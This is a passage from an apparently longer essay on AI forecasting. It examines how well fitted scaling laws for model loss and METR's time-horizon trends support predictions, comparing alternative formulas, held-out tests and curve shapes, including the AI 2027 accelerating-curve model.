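Some climate scientists have doubts because their models are known to simulate changes in temperature much better than temperatures themselves. In many regions the simulated temperatures are wrong by several degrees. These scientists suspect that the models leave out processes that have mattered little to past changes but could matter more later. Similarly, in the time-horizon data, METR's estimated doubling time is steadier than its estimates for individual systems. That steadiness is useful, but it doesn't show that the model has captured whatever produces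 the growth.

If past data are relevant but nobody can say even roughly how probable they are under the catch-all, it is indeterminate whether they support a given framework overall. Irrelevant data, by contrast, leave the probability of every forecast unchanged.

Stainforth and colleagues, who hold the more pessimistic view of climate models, suggest treating the spread of projections from a collection of models as a lower bound on the full range of uncertainty. A forecaster can treat a set of growth curves in the same way. If the curves that fit the data put a milestone between two dates, the uncertainty about its timing is at least that wide, because a framework missing from the set could put it earlier or later.

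## Checking a fitted scaling law

A forecaster fitting a trend to released AI systems has to wait for the next release for another data point. Researchers fitting a scaling law can train more models whenever they can afford to, choose their sizes, and hold out the largest ones to test the fit. If fitted data can support a framework anywhere in AI forecasting, it should be able to do so for scaling laws.

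The best-known scaling law predicts the loss of a language model from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss L is the average of −ln(p) over text kept out of training, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 4%. N is the number of adjustable weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite data. E is the *floor*, the loss that would remain if the model and data were both unlimited. The free parameters are E, A, B, a and b. Training takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs), the usual measure of compute.

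Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code. The models had 0.2 to 3.8 billion weights and saw 2 to 128 billion tokens. The best-fitting instance was

L = 0.2193 + 534.4/N^0.4853 + 76.07/D^0.2983

For a model with 6.37 billion weights trained on 127 billion tokens, the size term is 0.009 and the data term is 0.037. The predicted loss is 0.266, and the floor makes up 83% of it.

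### Fitting and refitting the law

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced this formula for language models and the usual way of fitting it in 2022. Their procedure compares the logarithm of each predicted loss with the logarithm of the measured one. The penalty for a gap grows with its square up to about 0.1%, and only in proportion to its size beyond that, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. The procedure starts from a guess at the five values and adjusts them in small steps until no small change improves the fit. Different guesses can lead to different answers, so it tries 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result.

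Hoffmann and colleagues were revising a law that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted in 2020, which also used powers of N and D but combined them differently. Kaplan's estimates favoured spending most extra compute on larger models, while Hoffmann's favoured increasing model size and data together, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. Hoffmann's version became known as the Chinchilla law, after a model that DeepMind trained this way.

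According to *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as which weights to count, how to count the compute in a model's last layer, and how well each team had tuned its training runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced the gap between the two laws in small two-layer models just by including or leaving out the weights that represent individual tokens.

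In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues recovered Hoffmann's data from the published figures and fitted the law again. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) recounts that the original values fit the recovered data poorly. The original confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, because the fitting program had stopped too early. The refit changed the five values and the intervals but not the rule of 20 tokens per weight.

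These corrections were all about which instance of the framework to use. They didn't test the framework, because everyone involved assumed that loss falls as a power of model size and data.

### Do the data pin down the values?

Mlodozeniec and Frei show that two fits can match the data almost equally well and still give very different forecasts. They used a curve designed to be ambiguous to generate ten artificial data points, with 2% random noise, for training runs between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs. They fitted the simpler law L = E + A/C^a, where L is loss and C is compute. Two sets of values for E, A and a scored within 1% of the best possible fit. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, one fit predicts that reaching the same loss takes 74.6 times as much compute as the other predicts.

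Trying many starting points can't show that no better fit exists, so Mlodozeniec and Frei used a method called branch and bound. They divided the possible parameter values into boxes and rewrote the law so that raising any parameter never lowers the predicted loss for any data point. All the predictions inside a box then lie between those at two opposite corners, where the parameters are all at their lowest or all at their highest. If the smallest error possible within those limits is larger than the error of a fit already found, the program discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and checks each half.

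The same method finds the range of predictions from all fits within 1% of the best. At 300 times the largest run, that range is 0.12 to 0.24, but the curve that generated the data is at about 0.045 there. That curve becomes less steep at around 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and then keeps falling as a power law. The fitted law can only become less steep by approaching a floor, so its fits represent the bend as the start of a floor. The range covers every close fit within the framework, but it misses the true value because the framework is wrong.

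Mlodozeniec and Frei also studied four real data sets of 81 to 149 runs each, including Hoffmann's and one from Meta's Llama 3. They fitted the five-parameter law to each in the standard way, with 3,125 starting points, and searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest run's compute and 20 tokens per weight, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

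Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits scored between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible fit, so matching them was sometimes easy. Starting the optimiser from more points usually narrowed the range. But the search for extreme fits wasn't exhaustive, so the true ranges for the same quality of fit could be wider. The ranges also aren't confidence intervals, because the analysis leaves out random variation between training runs.

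The factors are large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If model size and data grow in proportion, each grows as the square root of compute. With a and b both near 0.32, ten times the compute lowers the loss above the floor by only 31%, and lowering it by 10% takes almost twice the compute. A forecaster can therefore predict the loss from a given amount of compute fairly well and still be far off about the compute needed to reach a given loss.

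*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further a forecast extends beyond the fitted runs. If the exponent on compute is wrong by 0.01, the predicted loss above the floor is wrong by about 2% after a tenfold increase in compute and 6% after a 300-fold increase.

### Do other formulas fit as well?

Luo and colleagues fitted a second formula, the Farseer law, to their 117 runs. It has nine free parameters and lets the benefit of extra data depend on the model's size. Its mean relative error was 0.82%, against 1.03% for the Chinchilla law. The extra parameters probably don't explain this advantage. If the root-mean-square errors are in the same ratio, AIC favours the Farseer law by about 45 points, even after the penalty for its four extra parameters.

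But the two formulas have different floors, about 0.2 for the Chinchilla law and zero for the Farseer law. Luo and colleagues take the zero floor as a sign that scaling may have no limit, but the data are much too limited to show that. For a model with a trillion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, the fitted Chinchilla law gives a loss of about 0.23 and the fitted Farseer law about 0.075. Training this model would take over 20,000 times the compute of any run in the fit. The Farseer law fits the 117 runs better, but that is little reason to trust it so far beyond them.

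Videau and colleagues explain why the floor is so hard to estimate. In the Chinchilla law, extra data reduce the loss by the same amount whether the model is large or small. Their own formula, the Skaling law, drops this assumption by adding one parameter, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

Setting k to 1 recovers the Chinchilla law. On one large set of language-model runs, the estimated floor was 0.45 with k fixed at 1, but only 0.03 when k was fitted to the data. On another set, trained for the same study, fitting k lowered the estimated floor from 1.75 to 1.14.

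They don't conclude that the floor is close to zero. When k is below 1, the first part of the formula falls more slowly at large scales, so it can account for some of the flattening that the Chinchilla law attributes to the floor. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determined the total loss but not how much of it was permanent.

The assumed floor also affects the fitted exponent. Suppose the loss is 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, as compute rises tenfold each time. With a floor of 1, the remaining loss halves at each step, so the exponent is 0.30. With no floor, a power law through the first and last points has an exponent of 0.10. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can make real exponents look less than half as large as they are.

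Some alternatives to a power law do fit much worse. Barkeshli and colleagues compared a power law with an exponential, a + be^(−cx), changing either the model's size or the amount of data while keeping the other fixed. Both curves have three free parameters, including a floor, so neither is more flexible. With one exception, the power law's mean squared error was at least five times smaller, and often 50 to 100 times smaller. This is strong evidence for a power law over an exponential, but much weaker evidence for a power law over other curves that fall slowly. The same researchers also criticise the two-variable Chinchilla formula, which often fitted considerably worse than a small neural network trained to predict the loss.

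The exponent can also change partway through the data. In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) trained models to predict how metals interact with light, using seven data sets of 2,500 to 160,000 materials. Of the four curves they compared, a power law with a bend had the best score on the small-sample version of AIC. Ten times as much data reduced the loss by about 30% below the bend and about 60% above it. A researcher who had stopped at 20,000 materials would have badly underestimated the benefit of more data.

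Seven points are not many for choosing between four curves. But the bend was in roughly the same place for all three model designs, between about 27,000 and 52,000 materials. This is the kind of agreement Forster looks for, though it would be more convincing if the three designs had been trained on different subsets of data.

To account for such bends, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) propose a more flexible formula in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*. It can bend repeatedly, and can even represent loss that rises when a model overfits. Because the formula could fit so many different records, a close fit alone would be little evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues instead test it on held-out points, and report that it predicts them considerably more accurately than simpler formulas do.

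### Predicting larger runs

Held-out runs can separate formulas that fit the original data almost equally well. On the runs that Videau and colleagues trained themselves, the Chinchilla law explained 99.2% of the variation in loss and the Skaling law 99.8%. They then used both laws to predict the loss of three larger models, trained with about ten times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The mean error was 5.17% for the Chinchilla law and 0.70% for the Skaling law.

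The advantage was much smaller on the other large data set, where the errors for the largest models were 2.46% and 2.31%. The errors also depended on which runs were fitted. When Videau and colleagues fitted only the runs that used the least compute, the Chinchilla law's error on the same three models rose from 5.17% to 14.63%, while the Skaling law's rose only to 1.15%. The Farseer law, which did best on code, was usually less accurate than the Skaling law here, though Videau and colleagues concede that this may be partly because it is hard to fit.

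Luo and colleagues also trained three models as a test, each with more compute than any run in the fit. The Farseer law's errors on these models were between 0.1% and 1.0%, and the Chinchilla law's were between 1.7% and 3.5%. This is better evidence for the Farseer law than its closer fit was. But the test models used only about twice the compute of the largest run in the fit, so they can't show whether the floor is zero.

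Other researchers have tested much longer extrapolations. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a law to models that learn from particle-physics data, using runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. They then trained five models with up to 113 times as much compute. The law's predictions had a mean error of 0.26% and a maximum error of 0.66%.

Marin, an open project that trained a series of language models called Delphi, made an even longer extrapolation. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description published with one of the smaller models, the researchers registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it. That model had 25 billion weights and was trained on 600 billion tokens using 10²³ FLOPs, about 300 times the compute used to make the forecast. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

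Some extrapolations are less accurate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law for models trained on the same text several times, using models with 14 and 30 million weights. It then predicted results for models 2 to 20 times larger. The typical error on the larger models was about 8%, compared with 5% on the runs used for the fit.

| Test | Distance beyond the fit | Error in loss |
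| --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues, Chinchilla law | About 2 times the compute | 1.7% to 3.5% |
| Luo and colleagues, Farseer law | About 2 times the compute | 0.1% to 1.0% |
| Videau and colleagues, Chinchilla law | About 10 times the compute | 5.2% |
| Videau and colleagues, Skaling law | About 10 times the compute | 0.7% |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 2 to 20 times the model size | About 8% |
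| *Predict before you train* | Up to 113 times the compute | 0.26% on average |
| Marin | About 300 times the compute | Within 0.2% |

The two longest extrapolations in the table have the smallest average errors, so distance alone doesn't determine accuracy. Accuracy also depends on what the researchers vary, since it is easier to predict larger models trained by one well-tuned recipe than to predict every combination of size and data. Videau and colleagues fitted a separate power law of compute for each ratio of tokens to weights. Near the best ratio, these simple laws were more accurate than the Skaling law, but the researchers couldn't use them to find that ratio.

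The percentage errors also make the predictions look better than they are, because they are relative to the total loss, which includes the floor. For the code model with 6.37 billion weights, the Chinchilla law predicted a loss of 0.266, and Luo and colleagues measured 0.257, an error of 3.5%. But if the fitted floor is right, the law's prediction for the part of the loss that scaling can reduce was about 24% too high.

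Even so, Marin's result is good evidence for the law behind the forecast. Because the researchers registered the forecast in advance, they couldn't have fitted the law to the result or picked the best of several forecasts afterwards. The smaller runs didn't guarantee success either. The 81 small Delphi runs are one of the four data sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits can differ at least 14-fold in the compute they imply. The large run counts against many of those fits and, on Worrall's account, also supports the framework, because it wasn't used to set the parameters.

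The run at 10²³ FLOPs doesn't show that the law will hold for another factor of 300 in compute, because formulas that agree up to that point can diverge beyond it. The run also tested a particular training recipe, and a law can fail at a scale where the recipe no longer works well.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found such a failure. When developers run out of new text, they can train on the same text again, but too much repetition leads to overfitting. An earlier law by Lovelace and colleagues represents this by adding a penalty to the Chinchilla law:

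P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of times the model is trained on them, and P, δ, γ and κ are four more free parameters. When R is 1, the penalty disappears.

For 100 million unique tokens, the fitted law implies that the best loss falls until the budget reaches about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and then rises. This is odd because a developer could leave extra compute unused. The earlier researchers studied only small budgets, where the loss was still falling, so they did not correct the problem.

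Baron and colleagues attribute the rise largely to training settings that the earlier recipe kept fixed as models grew, such as weight decay, which discourages large weights. They adjusted these settings with scale and averaged the predictions of several models. The loss then kept falling, from 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs to below 3.20 at 10²⁰, whereas with the earlier recipe it had reached its minimum of 3.35 at 10¹⁹. They checked their recipe at budgets up to 12 times larger than those used to fit it.

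A forecaster who had relied on the earlier law would have mistaken a limit of the recipe for a limit of the data. The opposite mistake is also possible, since small runs may follow a smooth power law only because they are below the scale at which the researchers' settings stop working.

### What causes the power law?

Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law can summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism. Knowing the mechanism would help a forecaster because it could suggest when to expect the law to fail.

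One popular explanation is that scaling laws reflect power laws in the training data. Word frequencies follow a power law called Zipf's law, in which the second most common word appears roughly half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If a model learns common patterns first and rarer ones as it grows, its loss could fall as a power law.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether scaling laws require data that contain power laws. They built a random graph of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, and generated sequences by moving from point to point along randomly chosen links. Neither the graph nor the sequences contained power laws. They then trained small neural networks, similar to language models, to predict the next point. The loss still fell as a power law in both model size and amount of data, and the fits were nearly as good as, and sometimes better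 than, those for natural language.

So a power law in the loss isn't good evidence for a power law in the data. If both explanations make a power-law loss about equally likely, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, however well the law predicts larger runs. The result shows only that something else can produce the same shape, so word frequencies may still play a part in language models.

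A power law can even come from ordinary sampling error. Someone who estimated the chance of each step by counting how often it occurred would get an average loss of about

E + B/D

This is a power law with an exponent of 1, and it needs no special structure in the data.

Experiments that change a suspected cause are more informative. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on progressively simpler artificial versions of language, down to text in which each token depends only on the one before. As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. The complexity of the data therefore seems to affect how much a larger model helps, which nobody could have learned by fitting one power law to ordinary text.

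Großmann and colleagues used a similar approach to study the bend in their materials data. They suspected that the bend appears only in models with far more weights than the data required, so they varied model size and data together. Models with about a million weights followed a simple power law, and the bend returned in larger ones. This supports a link between the bend and model size but doesn't explain it.

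### From loss to capability

Most people want to know what a model will be able to do, but the formula predicts only its loss. Losses from different studies aren't comparable. The code models in Luo's study had losses near 0.26 and the language models in Baron's had losses above 3, but the studies tested them on different text, so we can't conclude from these losses that the code models are more capable.

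Within one study, loss can be a good guide to downstream capability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* compares models trained on repeated text with models trained on paraphrases. When the researchers plotted capability against loss, both groups fell on a single curve. A forecaster could therefore have estimated a model's capability from its loss without knowing which kind of training it had received.

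That is useful evidence for this step, but only for a limited range of training methods. Developers also improve models after this first stage of training, for example by rewarding correct solutions and letting the models work longer on each problem. These changes can make a model more capable without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

Marin also forecasts scores on benchmarks of general knowledge (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K). It first predicts loss from compute, then scores from loss. The 0.2% error is for the loss alone, so it supports the first step but is not evidence for or against the second.

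A small error in the first step can become a large one in the second. Suppose a benchmark score depends on loss through an S-curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^((L − 2)/0.05))

If a forecaster predicts a loss of 2.00, the predicted score is 50%. If the true loss is 2.04, the loss forecast is only 2% off, but the true score is 31%. A 0.2% error in the loss would change the score by only two percentage points.

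The S-curve has its own parameters, and these may be hard to estimate from small models. In this example, every model with a loss above 2.3 scores below 0.3%. Many different S-curves would fit such scores about equally well, but they could give very different predictions of when the score will start to rise.

Scores can also change abruptly while a model improves smoothly, for example on tasks with many steps. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, raising its success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 1% to 36%.

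Even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores doesn't show how much useful work a model could do. Forecasters who use training compute to predict when transformative AI will arrive also need evidence of how benchmark scores relate to useful work, and a scaling law that predicts loss doesn't provide it.

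## Checking a time-horizon trend

A time horizon is closer to useful work than loss is, because METR measures it on tasks like those people do in their jobs, such as fixing bugs and speeding up code. Forecasting from the test results takes two fits, the second built on the first, and an error in the first can look like a change in the trend.

### From test results to a trend

METR gives each AI system about 230 tasks, lets it attempt each one several times, and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to that system's results:

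p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the system's chance of passing a task that takes a skilled human t minutes. The two free parameters are h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. A system with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86 has an 80% chance of passing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of passing a 5-hour task.

The curve assumes that tasks of the same length are equally hard, that the human times are known, and that a system almost never fails a very short task. AI systems do sometimes fail trivial tasks, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. As a result, better performance on short tasks can lower the estimated horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows this for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026 with an estimated horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR altered the data so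 that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours.

METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the results, and the reasonable ones gave time horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. It tested which method predicted best by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time. The best method used the same β for every AI system, which suggests that estimating a separate β for each system adds more noise than information. That method gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes.

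Until 3 March 2026, METR's program also penalised steep curves by mistake, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. A strong system passes most of the tasks, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and overstates the system's horizon. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed those of earlier systems less.

The second fit is the straight line through the logarithms of these horizons. It assumes a constant doubling time but doesn't require each horizon to be accurate. If the tasks happen to suit AI, every system's horizon rises together, and the line moves up without getting steeper. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single horizon.

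Errors that vary with task length are more serious. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. On their own tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days. The people who estimated task times for SWE-bench Verified seem to have underestimated them most for the easiest tasks, which would lower the horizons of weak systems and make growth look faster.

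Something similar could affect METR's own trend. METR has timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks in its current set that are listed at 8 hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. It suspects most of its longest tasks are shorter than listed, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. If so, the estimated horizons of the newest systems are too long, and recent growth is slower than it looks.

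A different method gives some reassurance about the long-run trend. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how hard tasks are for AI from AI successes and failures on several benchmarks, and only then compares the result with human times. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, as METR's method requires, and the 50% horizon doubled about every six months.

### Four curves that fit the same results

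METR's line is only one possible shape for the trend. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 analysis on the online forum LessWrong, replaces the two fits with a single Bayesian model and tries four shapes.

The model comes from educational testing. Each AI system has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random amount. This random part turned out to be large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. A system's ability depends on its release date, also with some random variation, in one of four ways:

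- Linear: horizons grow exponentially.
- Quadratic: growth speeds up.
- Power law: growth can speed up or slow down.
- Saturating: ability levels off.

The analyst fitted all four models to METR's newer data, which runs up to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Their predictive scores differed by at most about 6 points. Each score comes from leave-one-out cross-validation and sums the log probabilities that the model gives to the left-out results. If the score were a log-likelihood, 6 points would correspond to a factor of about 400. But the total covers thousands of results, and those from the same AI system are related, so the gap is weaker evidence than that factor suggests.

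The test may also be a poor way to compare trends. If the program left out one result at a time, as is usual, it could estimate a system's ability from that system's results on all the other tasks. The trend would then hardly affect the prediction, so even a bad trend could score well. Leaving out whole AI systems, especially the newest, would test the trends more severely.

The forecasts differ much more than the scores. For each trend, the table gives the mean dates, with 95% intervals, for reaching two different horizons at 50% success. Some forecasters treat the longer horizon as the level required for automated coding.

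| Trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

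Like the frameworks C and S in the earlier example, these curves are close to each other over the past, so we have to choose between them mostly by prior plausibility. Averaging them would not be neutral, because the midpoint between the linear and quadratic dates for a 125-year horizon is spring 2031, outside the linear trend's 95% interval.

The analyst also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and used the data to estimate that date. The resulting probabilities for the date barely differed from the prior, which by Bayes' theorem means that the data were about equally probable whichever date was correct. A forecaster who reported the fitted date would be reporting an assumption, even though a statistical program produced it.

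The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because the model treats the human times as exact. The intervals depend on the priors as well. According to the LessWrong analysis, two AI coding assistants chose the priors, and the analyst thought they looked reasonable but did not test how much they affected the results.

The required success rate is another source of disagreement. For one of the newest systems, the Bayesian model gives an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes for tasks picked at random, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. METR's figure is 42 minutes. Thomas Kwa, the METR paper's first author, replied that METR's curve already reflects the mix of hard and easy tasks. A statistician who works with METR built another Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

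The choice of trend shape affects the forecast more than even this large disagreement about the level. Under the linear trend, switching from average to random tasks delays the forecast date for an 80% horizon of 125 years by 20 months. Switching from the linear to the quadratic trend brings the date for a 50% horizon of the same length forward by 31 months.

### Older data and a change of pace

Kwa also objected that the analysis started too late. METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and he expected some of the curves to fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that a linear trend and a power law that speeds up slightly would fit best.

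The analyst added the older data and refitted the four curves. The scores were now even closer, at most about 3 points apart, so the longer record did not narrow the choice as Kwa had expected. But all four curves fit poorly around a bend in the trend shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in mid-2024. Close scores can mean that the frameworks are about equally bad. Here the best description may have been in the catch-all, since none of the four allows a sudden change of pace.

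Korenblit, a data science student, then fitted a trend made of two straight lines. The bend came in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times as steep as before. The best-predicting blend of the bent trend and a single straight line gave the bent trend a weight of 64%. Korenblit calls this a lean rather than a clear win, because the two fitted almost equally well. The weight is not the probability that the trend really bent.

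*METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, describes a milder bend. It puts annual growth in time horizons at a factor of about 3 before 2024 and 10 since, equivalent to doubling times of 230 and 110 days. The post attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets.

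The two estimates roughly agree on when the pace changed but not on how much. Because the pace changed, the estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. The LessWrong analyst prefers to use only data from after the change and gets a doubling time of 4.3 months. METR gets about six and a half months for the whole period since 2019. A reader who sees only one of these trend lines can't tell that the starting year was in effect another free parameter.

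### Testing the old slope on newer models

New AI systems offer a better test than another fit to the same data. METR's 2025 paper gave a doubling time of 207 days. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. METR's current tasks give Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes, so the old slope predicts

60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes

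for Opus 4.6. METR measured 719 minutes, which is 3.8 times as long, or 1.9 doublings more. Even the fast end of the paper's 95% interval, a doubling time of 166 days, predicts only 254 minutes.

METR published the 60-minute horizon before its March 2026 correction and the 719-minute horizon after it. The correction doesn't explain the miss, since it shortened the horizons of recent systems. If it had changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon by up to 20% in either direction, the prediction would still have been between 153 and 229 minutes.

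The table compares predictions from the old slope with predictions from the 89-day doubling time that METR estimated from systems released since 2024. Both start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 60 minutes.

| AI system | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 89 days | METR's measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 51 | 71 minutes | 89 minutes | 121 minutes |
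| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 minutes | 215 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 minutes | 503 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 191 minutes | 888 minutes | 719 minutes |

All four systems did better than the old slope predicted, which is more convincing than one surprising result. But the four predictions start from the same estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and if that estimate is too low, all four systems would look better than expected.

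The estimate of 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 is sensitive to METR's choice of tasks and method. METR gets 431 minutes if it counts only its private tasks, and 458 if it keeps all the tasks but tries to correct for errors in the human times. Making both changes gives 320 minutes, and also using a slightly different success curve gives 309. These last two estimates are closer to the old slope's prediction of 191 minutes than to the new slope's 888, since the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 412. If the scatter is one doubling, a horizon of 719 minutes favours the 89-day slope by about 6 to 1, while 309 minutes would favour the 207-day slope by 2.5 to 1.

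METR warns against relying on the adjusted figures, because the correction for noise is very uncertain. The adjustments also make much less difference to older systems, and o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had already exceeded the old trend. On balance, the evidence is against 207 days as the current doubling time, but less strongly than the headline figures suggest.

### What the miss counts against

An exponential framework doesn't specify the doubling time, so a forecaster can respond to the miss by choosing a shorter one. Refitting the whole series still gives a prediction that is too low. Even with its new tasks, METR gets a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, which predicts a time horizon of 203 minutes for Opus 4.6. To come close to the measured horizon, the forecaster has to leave the early years out of the fit.

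The miss therefore counts against any steady exponential from 2019 to 2026, not only the version with a 207-day doubling time. It doesn't rule out exponential growth since 2024, but that is a different framework, because it adds a change of pace that the original line did not have. The data used to set the 89-day slope included o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so on Worrall's account their good fit doesn't support the new framework. Opus 4.6 does support it, because METR published the 89-day figure a week before Anthropic released the model. But the test was easy, since Opus 4.6 came out only ten weeks after Opus 4.5, less than one doubling at the new pace, and a gently accelerating curve would also have fit the result.

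Kwa and colleagues had raised the possibility of a faster recent trend in the original paper, which weakens the charge that a forecaster would choose 2024 as the starting year only because it lets the exponential fit. They noted that o3 was too far above the line for chance to be a likely explanation (p = 0.006), and said that a one-month horizon could come in 2027 or even late 2026 if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. They had little confidence in this trend because it rested on only seven leading models. Their figure of 143 days for models from 2024 predicts 321 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is also too low.

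Part of the speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, although the AI systems' abilities hadn't changed. Still, a doubling time of 109 days predicts a horizon of 542 minutes for Opus 4.6, so the new tasks affect the size of the speed-up, but it appears without them too.

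The forecast depends heavily on the choice of slope. Going from 719 minutes to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. At 89 days each, they would take until January 2027, or until April 2028 if growth returned to the old pace after Opus 4.6. A good fit to the data since 2024 doesn't rule out a return to the old pace, which *METR Time Horizons* predicts.

Some alternatives to exponential growth have done badly. A straight line through the horizons of GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) would give 87 minutes for Opus 4.6. Even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is 3.5 times that. The power-law model in the LessWrong analysis could represent slower-than-exponential growth, but the data did not support that version either.

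Later measurements also count against the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. Its inflection point was in June 2025, so the horizon should have grown by fewer minutes each month after that. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the measured horizon rose by about 400 minutes, more than the total rise in all earlier years. Most of that jump disappears on METR's private tasks. But METR has since put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, which is hard to reconcile with a trend that was already levelling off in mid-2025. An S-curve that levels off later is still possible.

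The evidence for accelerating curves is mixed. METR's original comparison found evidence against a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, but it used only data up to March 2025, before most of the recent speed-up.

### AI 2027's accelerating curve

The best-known forecast to use an accelerating curve is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One of its models gave a probability of about 40% to each of two trends, one exponential and one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If H₀ is the horizon at the start, T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the reduction, the horizon after time t is

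H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(−k), where k = ln 2/(−ln(1 − α))

The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, with T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, which makes k about 6.6. After 36 months the bracketed term is 0.2, and the horizon is about 9,900 hours. After 45 months the bracketed term is zero and the horizon is infinite.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected that this date doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. The horizon becomes infinite at t = T₀/α, which doesn't include H₀. With the same T₀ and α, a system that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day. The forecasters had also set α at exactly 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty, although small changes to it have large effects. An α of 5% puts the infinite horizon 90 months away, and 15%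 puts it 30 months away.

The forecasters replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. In their view, the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date, so a system with a shorter horizon is at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer.

This answers the nanosecond example. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If each of those doublings also took 10% less time than the one before, the first would take about 16 years, and an infinite horizon would be 163 years away. But the reply doesn't show that α is 10% or that the curve has this shape.

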